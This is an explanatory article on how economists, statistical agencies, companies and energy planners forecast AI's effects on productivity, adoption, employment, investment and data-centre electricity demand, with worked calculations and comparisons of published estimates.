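Forecasters then weight each industry's productivity gain by its share of the economy. Suppose AI makes its users 30 percent more productive and adoption rises by 40 percentage points in every industry. An industry with 50 percent exposure gains 6 percent, and one with 10 percent exposure gains 1.2 percent. If the first makes up 8 percent of the economy and the second 6 percent, they raise the economy's total productivity by about 0.5 percent and 0.07 percent, respectively.

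This approach can show why AI's estimated effect differs between countries. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) modelled slow, medium and fast adoption in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*. In these scenarios, AI adds 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth in countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom, which have large finance and technology industries and more widespread adoption. The gain is up to 50% smaller in several other G7 countries. Filippucci and colleagues state that these results don't necessarily represent the OECD's official views, though news reports often call them OECD forecasts.

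Uneven gains are another reason the weights can change. If software and banking become much cheaper while haircuts and nursing don't, people may spend a growing share of their income on haircuts and nursing, where productivity grows slowly. Economists call this the Baumol effect. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) account for it in a model of 65 American industries and still find that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth.

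The estimates differ in how they convert time saved into productivity gains. BCG counts time saved one for one as a gain in total factor productivity (TFP) and says that the OECD economists do the same. Acemoglu first multiplies the saving by labour's share of the cost, because saving an employee's time doesn't save the rent on the office. BCG then divides its TFP figure by a labour share of 0.57 to get labour productivity, whereas in Acemoglu's approach that division would only undo the earlier multiplication. With identical exposure, adoption and savings, BCG's approach therefore gives a result 1.75 times as large. BCG's approach is right if AI raises the productivity of equipment and buildings as much as that of staff, for example because a bank serves more customers from the same branch, but it overstates the gain if AI only saves staff time.

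Australia's Productivity Commission expects AI to raise multifactor productivity (the Australian term for TFP) by at least 2.3 percent over a decade, or about 0.23 points a year. That is three and a half times Acemoglu's estimate and a third of Aghion and Bunel's. Acemoglu's formula produces this figure if the share of exposed tasks worth doing with AI rises from 23 to 80 percent and his other inputs stay fixed, though other combinations would too. Dividing 2.3 percent by his labour share gives a 4.3 percent gain in labour productivity, worth about A$116 billion in today's economy. This equals the higher of the two amounts Browne quoted from the Commission, which suggests that the Commission converts between multifactor and labour productivity in a similar way.

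### What the formula leaves out

Exposure scores become outdated as AI improves. Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks by whether GPT-4, released in 2023, could help with them, and the trials behind the savings figures date from the same period. With these inputs, the formula estimates what would happen if firms spent ten years adopting the AI of 2023. Using that estimate to forecast AI's effect over the decade means assuming that later systems will not handle more tasks or save more time on each. That assumption has already proved false for many kinds of work.

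The formula also counts each saving only once, when AI takes over the task, so it can miss much of the gain from a technology that keeps improving. Jones and Tonetti, who studied the contribution of past automation to American growth, argue that most of the benefit comes after the switch. A firm that switches as soon as the machine is as cheap as the worker gains nothing at first, but the task then improves at the pace of machines, which in the industries they studied has been at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of human labour. In Acemoglu's estimate, AI takes over tasks worth 4.6 percent of GDP (20 percent times 23 percent). If those tasks then improved 3 points a year faster, they would add about 0.14 points to annual growth, twice his figure, and would go on adding to it after the decade ended. The addition would shrink if the tasks came to take a smaller share of spending.

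These estimates also leave out new products, because the list of tasks is fixed. An economist applying the formula to computers in 1980 could have estimated the savings on typing and bookkeeping, but the list would have had no entry for online search. Korinek and colleagues let new tasks appear at up to half the rate at which AI automates old ones. These tasks give people work but add nothing separate to output, so their model doesn't account for new products either.

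The formula also leaves out faster research. The forum post *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy and then excludes the most important ones. Aghion and Bunel say their own estimate may be a lower bound because it leaves out research too. They expect the savings on existing work to stop raising growth once every firm has adopted AI, whereas better research could raise the growth rate permanently.

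Korinek and colleagues include AI's effect on research and find that it matters little by 2030. Even in their extreme scenario, AI raises the economy's stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent, because research still depends on physical work and its benefits take decades to build up. They think this estimate is probably too low, since their model leaves out some ways better research could speed up automation. Leaving research out may therefore be a small error over a ten-year budget window, but it is much harder to defend in a 40-year projection. Models in which AI fully automates research can produce far faster growth.

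The formula also leaves out capital deepening, which adds to the effect on GDP. In the extreme scenario, the gains by 2030 are 13.4 percent for TFP and 32 percent for GDP. Automation moves work from people to computers, and the capital stock ends up 56 percent larger than it otherwise would. In the modest scenario, the gains are only 0.7 percent for TFP and 1.6 percent for GDP.

Other omissions can make the estimates too high. Hulten's theorem assumes competitive markets, but a few large firms dominate the supply of data and computing power for AI. Aghion and Bunel believe these firms kept out new competitors and held back growth after the first years of the internet boom, and warn that the firms could do the same with AI.

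### The case for a narrow estimate

Acemoglu defends the equation on the grounds that it "disciplines any GDP and productivity effects from AI". Someone who predicts a 20 percent gain has to say which tasks it will come from and how large the saving will be on each. For example, if AI cuts the total cost of the tasks it takes over by 25 percent, firms would have to use it for roughly 80 percent of the economy's work to produce that gain. Anyone can compare those inputs with evidence, which is hard to do with a general claim that AI resembles electricity. Adding estimates of the value of future products or faster research would make the result more complete but much harder to check, because no trials support those estimates.

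This is a good reason to calculate the narrow estimate and give it considerable weight over a few years, but not to use it as a central forecast for AI as a whole, because leaving an effect out of the sum amounts to assuming it is zero.

The measured savings may be too high for other kinds of work, because researchers have mostly tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success, such as drafting a document or resolving a customer's query. Acemoglu expects smaller savings on work that depends on context and has no obvious right answer. Allowing for this, he lowered his draft estimate for the decade from 0.71 percent to less than 0.55 percent.

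Saving time on a task raises output only if workers use that time productively. A lawyer who drafts a letter twice as fast may spend the time saved checking it, or waiting for a colleague who works at the old speed. BCG assumes that staff put all the time they save to productive use in the same job, which raises its estimate. It also uses the highest figure when a study reports a range of gains, which raises the estimate further.

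Anthropic's research suggests how large the discount might be. One study used conversations with Claude, the company's AI model, to estimate how much time people save, and its figures imply that AI makes workers about five times as productive on the tasks studied. Korinek and colleagues, who also work with Anthropic, start from a gain of only 35 to 57 percent, in line with field trials and results at leading firms. Their model uses logarithms, and on that scale their gain is about a quarter of the one estimated from conversations. With their other inputs for mid-2026, their gain implies that AI has so far raised TFP by about 0.3 percent, compared with 1.3 percent if the fivefold estimate is used.

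adhikars11 (2026), in *AI Economics*, a blog post that compares Acemoglu's estimate with one based on Claude usage, reports that the usage data give 0.7 to 1.8 points a year within the same framework. People choose to bring AI the tasks it is good at, so savings in those conversations are a poor guide to the average exposed task.

### Updated inputs

Some estimates from 2025 and 2026 use newer inputs, but not all of the changes raise the result. The top of the OECD economists' range for TFP growth rose from 0.6 percentage points a year in their 2024 paper to 0.9 in their 2026 paper. Their industry estimates also allow for some progress in AI, since BCG reports that their scenarios for the United Kingdom assume AI will become more capable.

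BCG uses the International Labour Organization's 2025 exposure scores and considers only what AI can do now. Where it has no strong evidence for an industry, it assumes a productivity gain of 15 percent, half the flat 30 percent it says other studies use. It estimates that AI would add 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth, less than the OECD economists find for the United Kingdom.

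Korinek and colleagues made the most thorough update. They start from observed use instead of expert ratings, and calculate that people use Claude significantly for tasks that make up 14 percent of the economy's work. This figure is not comparable with the 20 percent that Eloundou and colleagues' ratings implied in 2023, when AI was much less capable, because the earlier figure counts work AI could help with, not just work people already do with it. The 14 percent also dates from late 2025, includes only one company's AI, and gives half weight to tasks on which AI only assists.

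The 2030 estimates again use ratings to set the share of tasks exposed to AI. That share is 20, 30 or 50 percent in the three scenarios, roughly the range in the published version of Eloundou and colleagues' study. AI handles 20, 40 or 60 percent of the work on those tasks and makes that work 35, 57 or 123 percent more productive. The MIT Stone Center converts the resulting gains in total factor productivity (TFP) into 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points a year. The lowest figure is nearly twice Acemoglu's annual figure, mainly because it spreads about the same total gain over six years instead of ten. The highest is three times Aghion and Bunel's, and more than half of that difference comes from a larger productivity gain per task. Its exposed share is smaller than theirs, at 50 percent compared with 60.

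## How adoption and employment are projected

The task-by-task estimates all depend on how many firms will use AI by some future date. Economists often project that number by fitting an S-shaped curve to the share of firms using AI so far. Agencies that forecast employment instead project the whole economy first and then adjust the figures for particular occupations.

### The S-shaped curve

New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few possible users remain. The usual formula for this pattern is the logistic curve:

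*share of users at time t = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))*

K is the ceiling, the share that will eventually use the technology, r is the speed of adoption, and t0 is the midpoint, when the share reaches half of K. The curve describes a technology that spreads by imitation, with the share growing each year by about r × share × (1 − share/K). While there are few users, the last factor is close to 1, so the share grows almost exponentially whatever the ceiling is.

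Until late 2025, the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey included a question on whether firms used AI in producing goods or services. Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) reports that 3.7 percent did in September 2023, and the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank, reports 10 percent for September 2025. A curve with a 30 percent ceiling (r = 0.63) and one with a 90 percent ceiling (r = 0.54) both pass through these two points.

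| September | 30 percent ceiling | 90 percent ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3.7 percent | 3.7 percent |
| 2024 | 6.3 percent | 6.1 percent |
| 2025 | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| 2026 | 15 percent | 16 percent |
| 2028 | 23 percent | 35 percent |
| 2030 | 28 percent | 58 percent |

More readings from the same two years barely help to choose between the curves. EIG gives 4.6 percent for the beginning of 2024, when both curves are at about 4.4. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), finds that adoption grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025, which implies about 6 percent in September 2024. That is slightly closer to the curve with the higher ceiling, but a difference of 0.2 points is far too small to decide between forecasts that end up 30 points apart. The forecasts are also sensitive to dates. If the 10 percent reading had come about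 ten weeks later, the same calculation would give 27 and 53 percent five years on.

The two curves differ in how steep they can get. A logistic curve is steepest at its midpoint, where it rises by r × K/4 a year. That is 4.8 percentage points with the 30 percent ceiling and 12 points with the 90 percent ceiling, so several years of growth above 5 points would rule out the lower ceiling. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, finds that the trend steepened from 1.2 to 4.4 points a year around August 2024, which is already close to the lower ceiling's maximum of 4.8. He calls the date exploratory because he found it by searching the data for the best place to put a break.

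A sudden acceleration could also mean that the formula is wrong for AI, since it keeps r and K fixed while the product keeps changing. A building firm that had no use for the chatbots of 2023 may want software that can prepare its bids, which would raise the ceiling. Forecasters therefore have to justify the ceiling with other evidence, such as the share of firms whose work AI can do, and should publish results for several ceilings.

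### What counts as using AI

In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its question to ask about AI use "in any business function". The old wording left out simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). EIG reports that the measured share of firms using AI was 17.3 percent under the new wording, compared with 10 percent in September.

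Very little of that jump was new adoption. At Poleg's 4.4 points a year, two months of growth would add about 0.7 points, roughly a tenth of the rise. This is hard to check directly because a government shutdown stopped data collection from 1 October to 13 November, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*. A forecaster who missed the change and joined the two series would get a much steeper curve. With a 90 percent ceiling, it would reach about 83 percent in late 2030 instead of 58 percent.

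Other surveys find much higher adoption. Allen reports that about 41 percent of individuals said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports that roughly 70 percent of firms surveyed in four countries, including the United States, had adopted AI. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) attributes the differences in firm-level data more to survey design than to economics.

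Even within one survey, the AI adoption rate depends on whether economists count firms or workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses Census data from November 2025 to January 2026, finds that 18 percent of firms used AI and that those firms employed 32 percent of workers. The second figure is better for forecasting growth because large firms affect output more than small ones. Neither figure measures how much each firm uses AI. Among adopters, 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions, so adoption can stop rising while use within firms keeps growing.

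The survey also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, and their answers have been fairly accurate in aggregate. Allen finds that about 9 percent of firms surveyed in early 2025 planned to use it, and actual use reached that level by the end of June. Under the new wording, firms' answers around the turn of the year implied that adoption would rise from 18 to 22 percent within six months. The Census Bureau estimates that between 17 and 20 percent of firms used AI from December to May, which suggests that the later plans were slightly too optimistic, although some firms still had time to carry them out.

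A forecast for the whole economy can be right even when many firms' answers about their plans are wrong, as long as the firms that drop their plans are matched by an equal number that adopt AI without having planned to. Six-month plans help predict the next few readings, but not whether adoption will level off at 30 percent or 90 percent.

### Six steps to a job forecast

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects employment ten years ahead for about 800 occupations. Students, careers advisers and the agencies that fund training all use the results. The methods handbook for BLS's *Employment Projections* sets out six steps:

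1. **Labour force.** BLS multiplies the projected population of each age, sex, race and ethnic group by the share of that group expected to work or look for work. To project that share, p, it calculates ln(p/(1 − p)) for past years and extends the result in a straight line. This is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent.
2. **The whole economy.** A commercial model projects GDP. BLS gives it the labour force and a rate of productivity growth, and the model settles at full employment.
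3. **Final demand.** BLS divides GDP into what households, investors, governments and foreign customers buy, product by product.
4. **Industry output.** Industries also sell to each other. If an industry uses up 20 cents of its own product for every dollar it makes, final sales of $100 require output of 100/(1 − 0.2) = $125. BLS uses matrices to do this for all industries at once.
5. **Industry employment.** Equations estimate the hours each industry needs from its output, its wages relative to its prices, and a time trend that stands for technological change.
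6. **Occupations.** A table called the National Employment Matrix divides each industry's jobs among occupations. BLS economists raise or lower an occupation's share where they expect a lasting change.

AI could enter the projections at the second step as faster productivity growth, but BLS assumes that productivity will grow in line with past experience. According to the technical note to BLS's *Employment Projections* (August 2026), if productivity grew faster by the same amount in every industry, output would be higher and employment would not change. If some industries gained more than others, projected jobs would shift between them, but BLS has no data on which industries would gain more and considers a guess too speculative.

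The full-employment assumption matters more than anything BLS assumes about AI, because the method derives total employment from the labour force and so cannot project a future in which AI leaves many people without work. The OBR's fixed unemployment rate has the same effect in Britain. BLS warns in its technical note that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than it has in the past.

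State governments make the same assumption. The Oregon Employment Department's *The Jobs Most Likely to Be Affected by Artificial Intelligence in Oregon* explains that the state's projections follow BLS in expecting gradual structural change. If that expectation is wrong, both the national and state projections will be wrong, and a careers adviser who compares them will be falsely reassured when they agree.

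### How AI enters for particular occupations

AI affects the projections for some industries by increasing demand for their services. In the 2025–35 edition, BLS expects AI to help raise employment in data processing and computing infrastructure by 25.1 percent, or 120,400 jobs. It also expects AI's electricity use to help make utilities the fastest-growing major sector.

Most of the adjustments for AI's effect on how people work come at the last step. Suppose an industry has 1 million jobs, 5 percent of them for claims clerks, and BLS expects the industry to grow by 4 percent and AI to cut the clerks' share to 4.5 percent. The number of clerks then falls from 50,000 to 46,800, or by 6.4 percent. Because the shares must total 100 percent, the half point that the clerks lose, worth 5,200 jobs, goes to other occupations. Unless BLS also lowers the industry's total at the fifth step, AI in the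 projection moves jobs within the industry without removing any.

To decide which shares to change, BLS staff first used published exposure scores to find the occupations AI was most likely to affect, according to BLS's *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*. They then read research and interviewed experts. The handbook lists five reasons for changing a share: changes in what the industry produces, who employs the workers, how productive they are, which occupation does the task, and whether a machine does it instead. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* says that staff generally change a share only where there is convincing evidence for doing so.

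Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025), in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, explain the reasoning for individual occupations in the 2023–33 edition:

| Occupation | Projected change, 2023–33 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Car damage appraisers | −9.2 percent | AI can estimate repair costs from photographs |
| Customer service representatives | −5.0 percent | AI can do much of their core work |
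| Paralegals | +1.2 percent | AI speeds up document review |
| Lawyers | +5.2 percent | Someone has to check AI's output, and demand for legal services is strong |
| Financial advisers | +17.1 percent | Older clients prefer human advisers |
| Software developers | +17.9 percent | Cheaper software increases demand for it |

Most of these judgements concern demand and trust as much as what AI can do, and they can become outdated quickly. Machovec and colleagues at BLS expected the number of database administrators to grow by 8.2 percent because companies would need help preparing their data for AI. In the next edition's list of adjustments, BLS expected the occupation's share of jobs to fall as automation and other roles took over its tasks.

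Two earlier cases show what BLS counts as convincing evidence. In the early 2000s it projected a fall in the number of photographic process workers, before the employment data showed one, because digital cameras were already replacing film. In the 2010s it made no adjustment for self-driving trucks, and the number of heavy-truck drivers grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023. Machovec and colleagues present both as good calls, and BLS did get the direction right each time. But it projected that photographic process work would shrink by 23.6 percent between 2004 and 2014, and it shrank by two thirds, from 86,300 jobs to 28,800. BLS's caution kept it from wrongly projecting job losses for truck drivers, but also led it to underestimate the losses in photographic processing.

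A year of rapid progress in AI has hardly changed the BLS projection for office work. BLS expected office and administrative jobs to fall by 3.9 percent, or 761,900, in its 2024–34 edition, and expects a fall of 4.0 percent, or 752,100, in its 2025–35 edition. The projected fall in sales jobs has shrunk from 2.0 to 1.4 percent.

Recent employment data are moving in the direction BLS projects. According to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026), employment in 18 occupations that BLS had flagged as exposed to AI fell by 0.2 percent in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 percent. That one-point gap is close to the pace BLS projects for office work, which falls behind total employment by about 7.5 points over ten years, or about 0.75 points a year. However, the two groups of jobs are different, and a single year of data can't show whether the gap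 will widen.

BLS now also ranks occupations by their exposure to AI, but it doesn't use the ranking to produce its job numbers. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combines three measures of what AI could do in each occupation with two based on people's use of Claude and Microsoft Copilot, then sorts 831 occupations into four groups. TechInformed counts 206 in the highest group. The ranking is relative, so if AI became twice as useful in every occupation, the groups would stay the same. The three measures of what AI could do assume technology no newer than mid-2023. BLS soundly warns readers not to treat the categories as forecasts of employment or adoption, but students will find that warning hard to follow when their chosen career is rated "very high".

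### How accurate the projections have been

BLS checks its old projections once the target year has passed. Figures from its *Industry Projections* and two later evaluations show that it has both overestimated and underestimated total employment.

| Period | Projected job growth a year | Actual job growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–12 | 1.5 percent | 0.3 percent |
| 2004–14 | 1.3 percent | 0.6 percent |
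| 2006–16 | 1.1 percent | 0.6 percent |
| 2008–18 | 1.0 percent | 0.8 percent |
| 2012–22 | 1.1 percent | 1.3 percent |
| 2014–24 | 0.6 percent | 1.3 percent |

BLS blames the business cycle for much of this. Its method assumes full employment in the final year, but in 2012 and 2014 the economy was still recovering from the 2007–09 recession. BLS's *Industry Projections Evaluation* finds that the projection for 2024 was 6.0 percent too low, compared with 13.0 percent for a simple benchmark model. The shortfall was 9.4 million jobs, more than the 5.9 million increase BLS now projects for 2025–35.

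Errors in the total matter less to someone choosing a career than errors about which occupations will grow. BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* reports that the 2014–24 edition correctly projected whether employment would grow or decline in 19 of the 22 major occupational groups, or 86 percent. But 18 of the groups grew, so predicting growth for every group would have been right for 82 percent of them.

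BLS also compares its projections with a naive forecast in which every occupation keeps its old share of total employment. This is the best test of the step where AI enters the projections, because it ignores errors in total employment and measures only how well BLS predicted the changing mix of jobs. Across major groups, the errors in the shares add up to 9.6 percentage points for BLS and 11.5 for the naive forecast. Across detailed occupations, they add up to 19.6 and 21.1. Research into individual occupations therefore reduced the error by about 17 percent for major groups and only 7 percent for detailed occupations.

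Older editions of the BLS projections did poorly at predicting whether an occupation would outpace overall job growth. BLS was right in 57 percent of cases for 2006–16 and in 52 percent for 2008–18, and the second result is not much better than a coin toss.

*How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* (Heppner, 2025) finds that BLS often gets the direction of change right but has underestimated the total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. Photographic workers fit that pattern, as do data scientists, whose numbers grew by 553 percent when BLS had projected 23 percent. BLS's own evaluations can miss such cases. When the official list of occupations changes to include new kinds of work, some old and new categories no longer match, and BLS left those occupations out of its 2012–22 evaluation. New and fast-changing jobs are most likely to be left out, so the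 published scores may overstate the accuracy of BLS's projections. BLS changed its procedure for the 2014–24 evaluation to improve the comparison.

This record supports using BLS projections for the direction of employment change and for slow trends such as the growth of health care. It gives little reason to trust projections of how much a new technology will change employment, even when BLS correctly identifies the occupation affected.

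### China's adoption targets

In August 2025 China's State Council, or cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan, which sets targets for AI use rather than forecasting it. The plan calls for use of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

A forecast is wrong if the outcome differs from it, whereas a government may set a target it expects to miss, to make people try harder. The target also comes without a probability. To turn it into a forecast, an analyst has to estimate how much the government will spend, how local officials will respond, and how often they have met similar targets before.

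A logistic curve provides a rough check on whether the two targets are consistent. With a ceiling of 100 percent, a curve that reaches 70 percent at the end of 2027 and 90 percent at the end of 2030 has a speed of 0.45, somewhat slower than either American curve. It also implies that use was already about 45 percent when the State Council announced the plan. If the true figure was much lower, adoption has to speed up sharply to meet the first target. The American figure of 18 percent is not comparable with these targets, because the Census Bureau counts firms while the Chinese targets concern devices and applications.

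A target can change the outcome because people act on it. Ministries can buy AI systems and subsidise firms that install them, and provincial leaders may push adoption if they expect their superiors to judge them by it. Suppliers may expand before orders arrive if they believe the government is serious. Forecasts can have a similar but smaller effect. If students avoid a career because BLS projects a decline, employers may later struggle to fill the jobs that remain.

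Pressure to meet a target can also distort the measurement. The plan sets no precise method for calculating the rate of use, so officials have some freedom in what they count. A local government could install an AI assistant on every office computer and report full adoption while its staff kept working as before. A productivity forecast based on that figure would overstate the savings from AI.

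## How companies and power planners forecast demand for AI

Companies that sell AI risk far more on their forecasts than governments and statistical agencies do. A cloud company that builds data centres for customers who never come still has to pay for the buildings and the chips, while a government that misses an adoption target can set a new one. Power planners have to judge how much of what these companies plan to build will ever need electricity.

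### From expected use to capital spending

A company that sells AI starts by estimating how many customers it will have and how much each will use. It forecasts revenue from the number of customers and the price, and the number of chips it needs from total use and the computing each task takes. Suppose a developer has 10 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month, or $2.4 billion a year. In three years it expects 30 million subscribers, each using AI twice as much. Revenue triples and use rises sixfold. If better software and chips halve the computing needed per task, the developer needs three times its present computing power. Without that improvement, it needs six times as much. It also needs chips to train new models, and that number depends on its research plans and its rivals' plans rather than on forecast demand.

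The next step is to estimate what the computing power will cost. *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, an April 2026 report by Spencer and Singh for the International Energy Agency (IEA), puts the cost of a cutting-edge AI data centre at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt of capacity, or $40 to $50 billion per gigawatt (GW) (on file with Quebec's energy regulator, the Régie de l'énergie, 2026). That is five to ten times the cost of a nuclear power station of the same capacity. If the developer in the example uses 1 GW now, the extra 2 GW would cost $80 to $100 billion. The developer can rent the capacity from a cloud company, which then has to forecast whether the developer will be able to pay.

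Companies have to order power equipment and grid connections years ahead. According to the IEA's April report, transformers take two to three years to arrive, gas turbines around five, and grid connections as long as five to ten years in many places. These lead times make investment plans firmer than most statements about the future, because a company that has ordered transformers, signed electricity contracts and borrowed to pay for both will lose money if it cancels, while an executive loses little by making a wrong prediction. Capital spending will absorb almost all the cash that the largest cloud companies generate in 2026, and AI companies issued about $200 billion of debt in 2025.

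Some plans are much firmer than others. *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of IEA slides (Kauf, 2026), counts firm contracts for nuclear and battery power separately from conditional ones. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a summary of the April report, finds that only about a fifth of American projects to power data centres from their own gas plants have begun clearing land or building. Local concerns blocked or delayed 20 American data centres worth $98 billion in one quarter of 2025. Even a paid order shows only what the buyer believed when placing it, and the RAND review pointed out that the buyer may have been more afraid of a rival than confident of demand.

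### How company forecasts have turned out

Anthropic planned its computing capacity for tenfold growth a year. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said its revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, according to Clubic's *"It surprised us"* (2026). Comparing annual rates makes the shortfall look larger than it was by the end of that quarter. Demand growing 80-fold a year triples in a quarter, compared with a 1.8-fold rise at the planned rate. So if Anthropic began the year with the right capacity, by the end of March it faced about 1.7 times the demand it had planned for. Demand would have reached eight times the planned level only if the 80-fold pace had lasted all year.

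OpenAI overestimated how quickly ChatGPT would grow. iXBT.com's *ChatGPT closes in on the 1 billion weekly users mark* (2026) reports that the chatbot approached a billion weekly users about seven months later than the company had planned.

These two misses are compatible because the number of users and the computing they need can grow at very different rates. The IEA reports that major AI developers tripled their active users over a year while their revenue rose fivefold, so revenue per user rose by about two thirds. Video generation and agentic tasks, in which an AI system works through many steps on its own, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. A company can therefore attract fewer users than it expected and still run out of chips, which makes user forecasts a poor guide for power planners.

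The two cases are weak evidence of how accurate such forecasts are in general. Companies publish few of them, and journalists are more likely to write about a forecast that was badly wrong than one that was roughly right.

Capital-spending plans provide a longer record, and those for 2026 have risen repeatedly. The largest technology companies spent over $400 billion in 2025. In April 2026 the IEA put announced spending for the year at $715 billion, up 75 percent. That total included newer cloud companies as well as the largest four, and was based on analysts' estimates for Microsoft and company guidance for the rest. After first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone planned to spend about $725 billion (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Amazon then raised its plan to about $220 billion (Fortune, *Andy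 Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, 2026), and Alphabet raised its own to between $195 billion and $205 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*, 2026).

If these spending plans were unbiased forecasts, companies would cut them about as often as they raised them. A run of increases suggests that companies underestimated what they would spend, or that they prefer to announce a cautious figure first. Memory prices also rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, so part of the increase covers higher prices for the same chips rather than more computing. Forecasts of electricity demand based on capital spending need to adjust for this price rise.

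In the IEA's central projection, the 2026 surge in data centre investment does not continue. The projection implies investment of $3.9 trillion from 2026 to 2030, or an average of $780 billion a year. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) puts worldwide investment in 2025 at $565 billion. If that grew by 75 percent in 2026, the rate at which the largest companies' spending was due to grow, it would reach about $990 billion, and the remaining four years would average only about $730 billion. The two figures may not cover exactly the same spending, but an investor who expects spending to keep climbing after 2026 is forecasting far more than the IEA.

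### What the buyers report

Whether customers keep buying this much AI depends partly on what they gain from it. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey (2026) reports that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

These results make sense if AI projects take more than a year to pay off, but also if many of them never will. The profit figure can't distinguish between these explanations, and it could stay at 37 percent even as the gains within those firms grew. Executives' answers are also rough estimates, since few companies can separate AI's effect on profit from the effects of prices, wages and other changes that year.

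A cloud company's sales can rise for several years before its customers see returns, because firms that are scaling up agents pay for computing whether or not the agents earn anything. A forecaster who extends that sales growth to 2030 is assuming that those firms' finance directors will be satisfied when they review the results.

Some obstacles to adoption also have little to do with the quality of the AI, so improving a model doesn't by itself remove them. When the IEA surveyed energy companies, the largest barrier to using more AI was a lack of digital skills. Other barriers included fragmented data and concerns about privacy and cybersecurity.

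### Who gains from a high forecast

Companies that need to raise money benefit when investors believe in fast growth. Between March and October 2025, the stock-market value of "neo-clouds", newer companies such as CoreWeave that rent out computing power for AI, rose by 110 percent. By February 2026 they had lost almost all of that gain as investors began to doubt that the spending would pay off. In November 2026, Asianet Newsable reported that a fund holding such companies had fallen by over 43 percent since the start of the year. Data centres now cost more than companies can pay from their own funds, so how many get built depends partly on whether investors believe the forecasts. A high forecast that investors believe helps bring about the growth it predicts, because they finance the construction.

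Suppliers also have a motive to forecast high demand. A cloud company that expects a chip shortage will order early and may order more than it needs, in case the supplier delivers only part of the order. The supplier can then cite those orders as evidence of demand. Consultancies sell advice on adopting AI, and a forecast of large gains gives clients a reason to buy it. In much of the United States, regulators let utilities earn a return on what they invest, so a utility can profit from a forecast that justifies a new power station.

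Forecasters who benefit from high numbers can still be right, but their interest is a reason to look for evidence that runs against it or that costs them money. McKinsey sells AI advice too, so its finding that profits have not followed adoption deserves more weight than the opposite finding would. A non-refundable deposit is better evidence than a press release because the company has put money at risk.

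### From chips to terawatt-hours

Multiplying the number of AI queries by the energy each one takes doesn't work well as a way to estimate AI's electricity use, because both numbers change too fast. Energy use per task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten a year, according to the IEA, while people have moved to tasks that need far more energy. Replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1 percent of the electricity data centres use.

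The IEA instead counts equipment. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, which belongs to its 2025 report on the subject, explains that near-term industry projections of server shipments are the key input to its model. A forecast of this kind multiplies four things:

*electricity per year = installed server capacity × average utilisation × hours in a year × overhead*

Installed capacity is the number of servers in service times the power each can draw. Forecasters must keep updating the power figure, because the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025. Utilisation here means average power draw as a share of the maximum. Overhead covers cooling and everything else that isn't computing equipment. Cooling takes about 7 percent of the electricity in an efficient data centre run by a large cloud company, and over 30 percent in some that ordinary firms run for themselves.

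In the IEA's central projection, companies install about 20 GW of AI servers a year by 2030, excluding cooling. The next table shows how much electricity the servers installed in one year would use under different assumptions about utilisation and cooling. It leaves out smaller items such as storage and lighting.

| Average utilisation | Cooling takes 7 percent | Cooling takes 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
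| 60 percent | 113 TWh | 150 TWh |
| 80 percent | 151 TWh | 200 TWh |

The same shipment of chips could therefore add between 113 and 200 TWh a year. For comparison, all the world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025. Smith warns in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, slides from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, that the industry usually quotes a facility's nameplate capacity, which does not necessarily match its peak load or any figure a planner can use to calculate consumption.

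A planner who treated the nameplate capacity of the world's data centres as constant demand would overestimate their electricity consumption in 2030 by a factor of about two. Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026), a Hungarian account of the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, puts current capacity at 120 GW and says companies may add another 120 GW by the end of the decade. Running 240 GW at full power all year would take about 2,100 TWh, but the IEA projects consumption of about 1,000 TWh for 2030.

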